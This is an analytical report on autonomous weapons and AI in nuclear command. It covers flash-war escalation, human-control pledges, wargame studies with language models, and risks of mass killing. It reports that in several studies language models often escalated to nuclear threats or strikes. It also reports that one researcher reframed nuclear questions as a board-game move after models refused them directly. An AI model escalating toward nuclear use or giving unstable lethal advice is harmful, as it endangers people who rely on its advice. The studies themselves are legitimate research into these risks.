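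The same problem has returned with Golden Dome, the Trump administration's planned missile shield. In May 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told senators that its autonomous space-based interceptor could "hopefully" hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. Nobody could consult a president in that time. A government may deploy such a system despite the good reasons Parnas gave to distrust it.

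Lindsay's point about scarce data applies less to drones than it did when he wrote, because years of fighting in Ukraine have given both armies a great deal of video and constant practice. It still holds for nuclear war, which has no such record. Lindsay also expects automation to make armies too complicated for anyone to manage. This makes his argument less reassuring, since Perrow blamed the same sort of complexity for accidents.

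### Why leaders might fail to stop it

Leaders who wanted to stop the fighting would first have to judge whether the other side had meant to attack. Horowitz notes that it is hard to convince an opponent that a software failure was an accident. An apology proves little, since a government that had planned the attack would also call it a mistake. Holding fire while the enemy was still shooting would be more convincing, but it would be dangerous and hard to justify at home.

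Heads of government would also hear about the clash late. An exchange between swarms could end within a few minutes. The Gettysburg's crew needed about that long to order a ceasefire on a single ship, and news takes longer to reach a head of government. By then, leaders would be deciding whether to accept the losses or respond.

The pressure to respond would depend on what the drones were protecting. If they guarded an aircraft carrier or a missile brigade, their loss would leave it exposed, and its commander would have reason to ask for permission to strike before the enemy attacked it. A frightened government might agree even if it believed the first shot was an accident, because the other side might also be considering striking first.

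In peacetime, restraint seems much more likely than escalation, since governments have tolerated worse incidents. That judgment is less certain in a crisis where both sides already expect war and one of them loses something irreplaceable in the first minutes.

### How the fighting could turn nuclear

AI could leave a government less time to decide how to respond to a nuclear attack, feed its leaders false information, or make them fear losing their weapons if they wait. It could also give them better information sooner.

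Early warning is the most familiar example. Software could detect missile launches sooner than people can, but glints and decoys could cause errors, as they could in a swarm's software. If governments trusted the software completely, they might cut the number of officers who check its alarms. Even if the officers stayed, automation bias could make an officer in Petrov's position less willing to doubt the machine. But Horowitz asks why any military would fully automate early warning, given the consequences of a mistake. He also points out that faster detection would give leaders more time to think, though the Vincennes incident showed that they might not use the extra minutes to check the warning.

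AI could also help find the weapons a state relies on for retaliation. Many countries keep some of their nuclear missiles on submarines or on trucks that move to avoid being found. Drones could watch roads for the trucks, and software could combine the drones' pictures with other intelligence almost immediately. At sea, sensors could monitor narrow passages such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom. Task Force Ocean, a US Office of Naval Research project, set out to collect ocean data and train software to track submarines better than people do.

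Finding such weapons is much easier than destroying all of them. A truck that drives at 40 kilometres an hour can be 13 kilometres away 20 minutes after a drone spots it. Underwater drones have to be quiet, run for a long time on small batteries, and send messages through water, which carries them badly. An attacker also needs to succeed almost every time. Suppose a country has 40 missile trucks and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 40 is

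0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 13%,

so in most cases at least one truck survives to retaliate. Few leaders would accept those odds. But the country that owns the trucks does not know its enemy's real success rate, and it may become nervous long before the danger is real. It might then put its missiles on higher alert or consider using them first.

The speed of conventional fighting, a main subject of Horowitz's 2019 article *When Speed Kills*, is another danger and the most direct link between a flash war and a nuclear one. A government that fears losing both a conventional war and the people who can order a nuclear strike within hours might decide in peacetime to speed up its nuclear procedures. It could, for example, adopt launch on warning, which means firing before incoming missiles land, or pre-delegation, which means giving commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons under certain conditions. Both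 would leave less opportunity to discover a mistake. The counterargument is that nuclear states have always planned for losing a conventional war quickly, so a faster defeat would surprise them less than it might seem.

Some states might put nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles. In 2018 Vladimir Putin described a Russian underwater drone, now called Poseidon, that would carry a very large nuclear warhead. In theory it could wait near an enemy coast for years. Horowitz notes that outsiders disagree about whether it exists and how close it is to deployment. The United States decided against flying its new B-21 bomber uncrewed on nuclear missions, and the general in charge of its bombers said in 2016 that he liked "the man in the loop". An uncrewed vehicle has nobody on board to notice that something is wrong, but a small nuclear power could keep such vehicles at sea or in the air for months,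 where an enemy would struggle to destroy them, and so might feel less need to strike early.

Finally, some radars, satellites and communications networks serve both conventional and nuclear forces. An attack on one could look like preparation for a nuclear strike even if the attacker only wanted to win a conventional battle. Autonomous weapons could make such attacks more likely, because programmers can tell a weapon to avoid these sites only if they know where the sites are, and the enemy has good reason to keep that secret. Even a known site may be wrongly labelled, as the school in Minab was. This danger exists even if the nuclear forces use no AI, so promises about AI in nuclear command would not remove it.

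### Automation as a threat

A government might also automate nuclear weapons to frighten an opponent. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or the Dead Hand, to make sure it could retaliate if an attack killed its leaders. Accounts differ on how it worked and whether the Soviet military fully deployed it. In most accounts, if the system detected a nuclear attack and got no reply from the General Staff, it would have passed launch authority to local commanders, so a person would still have had to act.

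Today a state could use a similar machine to threaten as well as to deter. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite the state's own destruction. It becomes more believable if software will carry it out automatically. Joshua Schwartz and Horowitz tested this with more than 100 British members of parliament and over 1,000 members of the public, according to the Bulgarian news site Fakti. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear strike if NATO intervened. In one version people controlled the strike, and in the other an automated system did. With the automated system, the public was over 13% more likely to believe that Russia would use nuclear weapons, and the members of parliament were about 9% more likely to support backing down.

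The effect was moderate, and many participants did not change their minds. Responses to an imagined scenario are also only a rough guide to how a cabinet would behave. Even so, the experiment counts against the argument that leaders will avoid automation to keep their freedom to decide, because giving up that freedom might win them concessions. A government could get the same benefit by falsely claiming to have such a system, and its opponents could not easily tell that the claim was false.

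### Confidence in a second strike

Horowitz argues that the biggest influence on how dangerously a state automates is its confidence that it can retaliate after a nuclear attack. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a leader receives a warning and believes with probability p that it is real. Let L be the extra loss from waiting if the attack is real, and C the loss from launching if the warning is false. Launching immediately has the lower expected loss only if

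p × L > (1 − p) × C, which means p > C/(C + L).

If waiting would do as much harm as a mistaken launch, the threshold is 50%, the chance Petrov gave in 1983 that the attack was real. If the country's forces would survive and waiting would do only a hundredth as much harm as a mistaken launch, the threshold is about 99%. No leader would put numbers on these losses, but the formula shows that protecting the forces can make a false alarm less dangerous even if the warning system doesn't improve.

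A state with well-protected forces therefore has little reason to take risks for speed. Horowitz expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to find automation more tempting than the United States does. He explains Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear vehicles partly by its weaker conventional forces. The introduction to ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with two former US officials, likewise says the conversation will explain why Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States does not. Horowitz also thinks autocrats may be more willing to automate because they worry their soldiers will disobey.

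How badly a state misjudges the technology depends on how long it has used it. Horowitz describes three stages:

- In the automation bias period, which he considers the most dangerous, people overrate the technology, and a military might trust software with early warning too soon.
- In the trust gap period, accidents and disappointments have made people trust it less than it now deserves. During the American Civil War, for example, leading Union generals preferred muzzle-loading rifles although better breech-loading ones were available. A nuclear force at this stage might ignore software that could have exposed a false alarm.
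- In the calibrated period, experience has brought people's expectations into line with what the technology can do.

States may not go through these stages smoothly. An accident can set adoption back, and training can reduce automation bias early on. Horowitz also accepts that slightly too much distrust of a missile-warning system might be useful. Technical progress could be safe if it is very slow, because nobody would deploy the software, or very fast, because the software would soon become reliable. The worst case is software that impresses people enough that they use it before it is reliable.

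Together, the two parts of Horowitz's argument suggest that the greatest danger comes from a state that doubts its second strike and has just acquired an impressive new system. That is plausible, but AI also affects how confident states are in their second strikes. If AI helps one country track its rival's missile trucks, the rival becomes less confident and, by his reasoning, more willing to automate. States that are cautious about automation now might therefore become less so.

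Perimeter also suggests that to feel safe, a state has to trust that its leaders and communications would survive an attack along with its weapons. The Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear warheads when it built the system, so it can hardly have feared losing them all, but it could have lost its leadership in a sudden strike.

Horowitz admits that he has no empirical evidence from nuclear forces. He bases his three stages on other technologies and on studies of overconfidence. His theory predicts, for example, that vulnerable states will automate first, but testing its predictions would require knowing what is inside nuclear command systems, which governments keep secret.

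### Promises to keep people in control

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". War on the Rocks' *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2024) notes that France, the United Kingdom and the United States had issued a similar document in 2022. Horowitz counts China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States as having made the commitment, but not Russia.

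The US Congress adopted a version of the principle in the defence act that became law in December 2024. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* records that section 1638 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The policy still allows AI in early warning and strategic communications, according to *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* by Encode, a campaign group that helped to draft the section.

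These promises cover less than they seem to. The Lima statement is about the decision to use nuclear weapons. If faulty software led a president to believe that missiles were on their way, and the president ordered a strike, a person would have made the decision and both countries would have kept their word. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review went further by promising a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing" the president's decision as well as carrying it out, but it was only a statement of one government's policy.

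War on the Rocks' 2024 article makes a similar criticism and proposes that governments set a maximum acceptable probability of accidental launch, as regulators do for accidents at nuclear power stations. Governments would then have to assess the whole system, including the people in it. Such a small probability is hard to measure. Nuclear power stations have decades of operating records, but a new warning algorithm has never been used in a real nuclear attack. The assessment might still be worth doing, because engineers who look for ways a system could fail often find some they can fix.

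Wider agreement has been hard to reach. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted by 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The nine opponents included France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, adds that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained. Three of the opponents had promised human control in 2022. They may have been reluctant partly because the resolution covers whole command systems, while the Lima statement covers a single decision.

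Paul Scharre and Michael Depp described "modest progress" towards agreement on human control in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (War on the Rocks, 2026). They also thought that nuclear operations were "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence and office work in the Pentagon's adoption of AI. In October 2026 India told a UN committee that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (News India Times, 2026).

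Older arms control was meanwhile weakening. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026, as Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* notes. In May, a conference to review the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026).

The next hope for an agreement was a meeting of Trump, Xi and Putin in Shenzhen on 19 November. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, a Russian report that relies on the South China Morning Post, reported that the three countries were seeking an agreement there on human control of nuclear weapons. Their declaration repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised talks on nuclear risks but set no date, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration'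 from unprecedented summit* (2026). Neither that account nor News' *China, Russia, US say nuclear war cannot be won* (2026) mentions any commitment on AI in the declaration. Trump said separately that he and Xi agreed that guardrails for AI were good. Gulf News reports a pledge of closer cooperation on AI but nothing about nuclear decisions. The Lima statement therefore seems to remain the only public promise of this kind between rival nuclear powers. It is not a treaty, and neither side can verify it.

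At a UN conference on 4 December, the 75 countries that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep those weapons under human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

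## What wargames and simulations with AI models show

No flash war is on record, so researchers have people or computers play out the crises that might lead to one. In a wargame, players make decisions in an invented conflict and deal with the consequences. The players used to be officers, officials and academics, but many recent games use AI models instead, because a computer can play hundreds of games in the time it takes to gather a group of experts.

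### Games with human players

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak, Button and colleagues, 2020) used a wargame with human players to explore how AI and autonomous weapons might affect a conventional conflict. Of the games played by humans, it is the closest to the flash-war question. Players signaled resolve through how much autonomy they gave their weapons. The speed of the autonomous systems then led to inadvertent escalation.

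If giving weapons more freedom to fire makes a government look determined, that government has a reason to do it in a crisis, when a mistake would be most dangerous. RAND expected machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals of de-escalation. The RAND exercise was a single exploratory game, so it shows that this kind of escalation can happen under the researchers' rules, but not how often it would happen in a real conflict.

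In the wargames that political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg described in *Wargame of Drones* (2022), national security professionals faced a crisis in which an enemy shot down either a drone or a crewed aircraft. They retaliated less for the drone. This supports the idea that a government could overlook a clash that destroyed only machines, as Trump did in 2019. But Lin-Greenberg's drones were remotely piloted and his players had time to discuss their response, so the games are better evidence of what leaders would do after a flash war than of what would happen in its first minutes.

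RAND's game also suggested that uncrewed forces may deter attacks less well than crewed ones, perhaps because an attacker expects a stronger response to killing sailors than to sinking drones. Uncrewed forces could therefore invite more small attacks while making each one less likely to start a war.

Breaking Defense reports on another wargame with human players, which CNAS ran with the Hoover Institution. The expert players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety protocols for uncrewed vehicles even if China refused to follow them. Their conclusion is an expert judgement rather than a measurement of escalation.

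### The first games with language models

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text and writes text in response to prompts. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and co-authors had five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, make decisions for invented nations, while another model described the consequences. Some scenarios involved an invasion or a cyberattack.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that every model escalated at first. Peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones, but most models occasionally chose extremely violent actions, including nuclear attack. The paper also reports that Xu and co-authors got similar results in 2025 from 12 newer models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and o1.

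An early version of *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and co-authors, compared 107 national security experts playing out a fictional crisis between the United States and China with language models simulating players in the same game. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed considerably with the scenario. The game had no nuclear options.

Newer models have replaced the ones tested in both 2024 studies, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. But Lamparth's comparison with humans is still valuable, because without one it is hard to tell whether a model is unusually aggressive or the scenario would make almost anyone escalate.

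### Kenneth Payne's nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Kenneth Payne, 2026) is the best-known recent study. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On each turn, each model wrote an assessment of the situation, predicted its opponent's next move and announced what it intended to do. It then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Neither model saw the other's choice until both had decided.

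In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic strike, meaning an attack on the enemy's homeland. The models differed considerably:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
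| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The university's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), applies the 95% figure to nuclear threats. The paper gives 95% both for games in which the two sides exchanged nuclear signals and for games with tactical nuclear use.

Nuclear threats and strikes seldom made the opponent back down. The other side reduced its level of force after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which include threats, and after only 18% of actions that involved tactical nuclear use or worse. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest action any model took was to return to its starting position.

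GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a game had a deadline. In games without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost all four games against other models. When there was a deadline, it used them in every game and won six of eight. Payne suggests that its training had made it restrained only up to a point. A model that looks cautious in one safety test may therefore not be cautious in another. But each deadline was part of a particular scenario, so he could not fully separate its effect from that of the scenario's other details.

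The sample is also small. Each model made 14 appearances, counting both sides when it played itself. Claude never reached all-out nuclear war in any of them. If those appearances were independent, a model with a 19% chance of doing so each time would still have a 5% chance of such a clean record, because

(1 − 0.19)¹⁴ ≈ 5%.

So the zero in the table does not establish that Claude had a firm limit.

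### Did the models escalate, or did the game?

Payne's rules rewarded escalation. After each turn, the side that had chosen the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a side that got five points ahead won the game. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, but a model that made concessions while its opponent attacked would have lost territory. This makes it less surprising that no model conceded anything.

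The scenarios also encouraged bold moves. In one game, Claude justified a bold opening by citing the statement in its instructions that the opportunity might not come again. A human player given the same instructions might have been bold too.

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a small test of this explanation. The researchers, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, had AI models play two nuclear powers with a border dispute. The models could make any move they liked and set their own goals. In the first version, the models made nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, the researchers gave one side, Red, extra tactical nuclear weapons, and the models again avoided war. The models used nuclear weapons only in the third version, in which Red had explicit instructions to resolve the dispute on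 its own terms.

League and Dawson's experiment is not a replication of Payne's study, since they ran each version only a few times and did not name the models. They also changed both the goals and the menu of options, and say they don't know which mattered. They propose a few hundred runs with one model in one scenario, changing one factor at a time. Those runs would be cheap, and they ought to be done before anyone draws policy conclusions from the 95% figure.

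Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, attribute more of the escalation to the models' training data. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and far fewer texts explain how to accept a limited defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts in private. A model trained on public texts would learn the threats but not the doubts. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it by training a model on different texts.

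Even if the scoring rewarded force, the rules cannot fully explain the models' behaviour, because different models escalated to different levels in the same scenario. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a scenario about defending an alliance, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. Claude and Gemini escalated to threats of strategic strikes in that scenario.

The results on all-out nuclear war require the most caution. It occurred three times, and in Payne's main account only Gemini chose it deliberately. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear option, which a rule simulating accidents then raised to all-out war. But in some of the paper's footnotes, Payne writes that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war itself. A post on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, criticises how Payne designed and interpreted the accident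 rule.

That criticism seems fair. Each nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally becoming one to three steps more severe, and accidents never made an action milder. At 10% per action, a game with ten nuclear-level actions would have at least one accident about 65% of the time. The rule is useful for studying how models respond to an accident, since only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended. But how often accidents led to all-out war depended heavily on the probability Payne chose.

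### Larger samples and simpler questions

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) avoided some of these problems by asking models for a single decision instead of running a game. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them on crises and the rest on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which country the model advised and added sentences to some versions, which produced 9,514 prompts. They collected about 380,000 answers by giving each prompt five times to each of eight models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B.

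In the crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. Nuclear threats were much more common, at between 8% and 22% of answers depending on the model. This looks far milder than Payne's 95%, but his figure counts games and this one counts single decisions. Payne's games lasted 16 turns on average, so the two players made about 32 choices per game. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being nuclear use, the chance of at least one in a game would be

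1 − 0.98³² ≈ 48%.

Even a low rate per decision can therefore produce nuclear use in about half of all games. The rules and scenarios probably account for much of the gap between that share and 95%.

The answers were also inconsistent, with all five runs of the same crisis prompt agreeing only 43% of the time. For 24% of these prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked such a question only once could not tell that asking again might produce the opposite advice. Gemini was the most consistent model in the crisis scenarios, but it also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

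The country the models advised affected their answers more than the added sentences did. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Adding sentences that said the country's survival was at stake and raised the possibility of a nuclear strike increased the rate by at most about eight percentage points. Some of the difference between countries may reflect their real policies rather than bias.

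Jensen and colleagues also checked whether their list of options was constraining the models' choices by repeating a small sample of the questions with "None of the above" added. Models chose it in 12 of 64 crisis answers, usually to combine listed options or attach conditions to them. In the arms control questions, where the original options were to cooperate or not, they chose it in 14 of 24 answers, each time proposing cooperation with conditions. Payne offered many more options, but a fixed list still leaves out some of what a diplomat would try.

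The language a model reasons in can change its decision. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models the last move of an invented conflict. Only their side had nuclear weapons, and launching guaranteed victory without retaliation. Touchent told the models that the leadership expected to win but told them nothing about civilians. Touchent tested three versions in four languages, with 30 runs for each combination.

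When neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of English runs and 17% of Japanese ones. When its side was already certain to win, it launched in 40% of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. Five other models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, launched in most runs whatever the language.

Touchent then kept the second prompt in English but told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in. It launched 37% of the time when told to reason in Japanese and 93% of the time when told to reason in English. The rate for the same prompt without any instruction about reasoning had been 40%, so a single sentence telling the model to reason in English, which had nothing to do with strategy, more than doubled the launches.

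GPT-5.2 was tested in all three studies. It launched in at least 93% of Touchent's runs, chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers to Jensen and colleagues, and went from restraint to nuclear strikes in Payne's games when it had a deadline. A description of how aggressive GPT-5.2 is must therefore specify the scenario, the options and the wording to be useful, and it applies only to that version of the model.

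### From a language model to a drone

The percentages from these studies cannot be used to estimate how often one drone swarm would return another's fire, because a language model playing a president does a very different job from the software on a drone. Payne's models produced about 780,000 words over 329 turns, or roughly 1,200 words per player per turn. A drone's targeting software classifies a sensor reading and applies a rule, perhaps within a fraction of a second, without any reasoning about its country's reputation.

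These studies are more relevant to decision-support systems such as Maven, which reportedly included Claude. Unstable advice could matter a great deal if a tired staff officer accepts the first answer. But the studies tested models without the documents, instructions and checks that a military system would add, and none of the three recent ones measured what people do with the advice. Officers might follow a reckless suggestion because of automation bias, or they might find it absurd and stop using the system.

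All of these games are harder to interpret because they have no real stakes. Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy researcher quoted in TechSpot's *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, suggests that models may not understand stakes as humans do. Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. Human players also know that nobody will die, and League and Dawson point out that wargames encourage people to act when real leaders might wait. Nobody can compare the choices of models or people in these games with those made in a real nuclear war between states, because there has never been one.

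To study flash wars, it would be more useful to simulate the weapons themselves. Researchers could give each simulated drone a sensor range, an error rate and a rule for opening fire, then run thousands of encounters and count the shots that follow a false alarm. None of the studies above did this. Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020), in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, came closer to the level of individual weapons by adapting a commercial tabletop wargame to include remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles. They wanted to see how such vehicles would perform in a battle that had already begun, and did not set out to test whether the vehicles could start one.

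There is an older mathematical model of two sides reacting to each other. In the 1930s, Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and meteorologist, described arms races with a pair of equations. If x and y are the two sides' levels of armament,

dx/dt = ky − ax + g and dy/dt = lx − by + h.

Here k and l measure how strongly each side reacts to the other, a and b measure how much the cost of its own arms restrains each side, and g and h represent standing grievances. Arms levels stabilize only if ab is greater than kl, meaning that restraint outweighs reaction. If k and l are both 0.8 and a and b are both 1, kl is 0.64 and the race levels off. If k and l rise to 1.2 while a and b stay at 1, kl is 1.44 and the race escalates without limit.

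The ratio kl/ab works much like the feedback gain between two swarms. Richardson applied his equations to military budgets, which change over years and which governments at least partly publish. An army with autonomous weapons could measure its own k by testing its drones, but it would have to guess the enemy's l.

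## Other long-term risks: mass killing, easier wars, seized power and lost control

Autonomous weapons pose four other long-term risks: mass killing by a few people, wars that are easier to start, seizures of power, and weapons that escape their operators' control. Unlike a flash war, which requires autonomous weapons on two hostile sides, these can happen when only one side has them. An agreement between rivals to slow down their weapons would therefore do little about most of these risks.

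### Mass killing by a few people

Killing a very large number of people with ordinary weapons takes many killers. Somebody has to recruit, feed and command them, and some may refuse, desert or warn the victims. Aguirre (2020) argues in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* that autonomous weapons could remove that limit. In his argument, one person describes the targets and software finds people who fit the description, so the number of deaths depends on how many weapons that person can afford rather than on how many people will help. Anthony Aguirre works with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against these weapons and popularised the word "slaughterbots" with a 2017 film.

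Aguirre estimates that mass production could bring the price of a small killer drone down to $100. He assumes that half of the drones succeed and that delivery doubles the cost, which gives

$100 × 2 ÷ 0.5 = $400 per death,

or $40 million for 100,000 deaths. For comparison, he cites an estimate that a 100-kiloton nuclear weapon would kill about 200,000 people in San Francisco.

*Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) compares this price with those of existing weapons. It cites estimates of $18 million to $53 million for a North Korean nuclear warhead. If one warhead killed 100,000 people, it would cost $180 to $530 per death, which is close to Aguirre's figure for drones. The paper's broader comparison suggests that swarms would be somewhat less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction.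 Swarms would therefore attract buyers because they require no uranium or plutonium and no weapons programme costing billions, rather than because of their price per death.

The $400 figure also depends heavily on its assumptions. If defences stopped nine drones in ten, the cost per death would rise to $2,000. If each drone also cost $500, the cost per death would be $10,000, and 100,000 deaths would cost $1 billion.

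Founders Pledge reports that Ukraine's drones can kill a Russian soldier for around $1,000, without saying what that includes, and concludes that they have almost reached Aguirre's figure. But people fly most of these drones to their targets, so each death still takes an operator's time. The Ukrainian figure makes Aguirre's price more believable, but it does not show that one person could direct thousands of weapons, which is the most important part of his argument.

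### Are swarms weapons of mass destruction?

Aguirre thinks that some autonomous weapons are weapons of mass destruction. He defines a weapon of mass destruction as one that lets a single person directly kill many people without an army or much other support. A swarm of small drones that hunt people would meet that definition, but a tank would not. The usual definition lists nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological weapons, so it would exclude the swarm no matter how many people the drones killed.

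Drone swarms are only partly comparable to nuclear weapons. Maas and co-authors quote drone-swarm researcher Zachary Kallenborn as saying that a swarm could cause as much death and injury as the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but probably not as much as most larger nuclear weapons. Unlike a nuclear weapon, a swarm would leave buildings standing and could target particular people.

A government could use that ability to save lives, by telling its drones to attack only soldiers or never to attack children. It could also tell them to attack an ethnic group or everyone on a list of names. Aguirre expects leaders to use swarms more readily than nuclear weapons, because selecting the victims would ease their moral doubts and the conquered territory would remain usable. If he is right, swarms could kill more people over time than nuclear weapons, which are far more powerful but less likely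 to be used.

A critic who replied to Aguirre under the heading *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety* pointed out that three years after the slaughterbots film, the weapon had still not appeared, despite claims that it was cheap and feasible. That is a fair point against the film's urgency. It is weaker evidence about what a large state could do if it tried, and states have put far more money into drones since then.

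### Why a global catastrophe is not yet likely

Maas and colleagues count an event as a global catastrophe if it kills at least one million people, in several regions of the world, within a few years. They conclude that drone swarms are unlikely to do this in the near future, partly because nobody could make enough drones. If half the drones failed and the rest killed one person each, a million deaths would take two million drones. In 2019 the defence information company Janes expected buyers worldwide to purchase only about 2,000 attack drones over the following decade.

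The war in Ukraine has made that forecast look badly wrong. If SkyFall can build 50,000 interceptor drones a month, as it claims, it could make 2,000 in just over a day and two million in 40 months. Interceptors target aircraft, not people, and the company has reasons to exaggerate, but a shortage of factories would probably not stop a large state from building drones on that scale today.

The political reasons for doubt have held up better. States that want to threaten whole cities have other weapons that do it faster, and a state that attacked with a swarm would have to expect retaliation. In *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, Turchin names four conditions for autonomous weapons to become a global catastrophic risk:

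- Drones cost less than $1 each.
- Defences against drones lag behind.
- Armies come to see swarms as a strategic weapon for killing civilians.
- More general AI develops slowly compared with narrow AI and manufacturing.

The first of these is a long way off even by Aguirre's estimate, and Ukraine's interceptors suggest that defences are getting a lot of money and attention. In *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) also found it hard to describe a plausible way for autonomous weapons to directly cause a global catastrophe, but they thought the spread of these weapons would raise the risk of one, presumably by making other conflicts more dangerous.

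But a threshold of a million deaths in several regions would exclude a government's use of swarms to kill 500,000 of its own citizens. Maas and co-authors mention genocide and mass repression as possible exceptions to their conclusion and call for more research on them. These cases deserve more concern than an attack on a foreign city, because the victims would have no air defences and no way to retaliate.

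### Spread to armed groups

Drones are easier to get than nuclear weapons, and armed groups have already used them, for example against oil pipelines and airports during the war in Yemen. The newsletter article *Autonomous Systems Wage War* argues that low cost and versatility make terrorists more likely to get more autonomous drones too, but it gives no data on how many groups have them.

An armed group would struggle to kill on the scale of a state because it would have to gather a very large number of weapons without being caught. Maas and co-authors think it unlikely that any group could cause a global catastrophe this way. A group would need far fewer weapons to kill dozens of people.

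Forecasters on the site Metaculus have estimated the chance that "slaughterbots" will kill at least 50 people outside a military conflict by 2035. In late 2024, the combined forecast of 53 people was 68%. By October 2025 it was 80%, according to the page for a related Metaculus question (2021). The latest available figure is 75% (Founders Pledge, 2026).

These forecasts come from a few dozen volunteers, who have no past cases to go on. An earlier Metaculus question was whether an autonomous weapon would assassinate somebody by 2025, and the answer turned out to be no. The later question places no limit on who uses the weapons, so the killers might be police as well as terrorists. Fifty deaths is also one twenty-thousandth of the threshold that Maas and co-authors use, so a forecaster can consistently expect a deadly attack within ten years and still think a global catastrophe unlikely.

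### Would wars become easier to start?

A government that goes to war usually has to explain to voters and families why its soldiers are dying. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) argues that autonomous weapons would weaken this restraint. If machines replaced soldiers in combat, fewer of the attacker's soldiers would die, so people at home would object less and leaders would attack more often.

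The paper assumes that autonomous weapons comply with basic military ethics and kill no more civilians than soldiers would, so its argument does not depend on the weapons making mistakes. This generous assumption makes the argument harder to dismiss, because better weapons would then make the problem worse. An army that could rely completely on its machines would have the least reason to fear losses.

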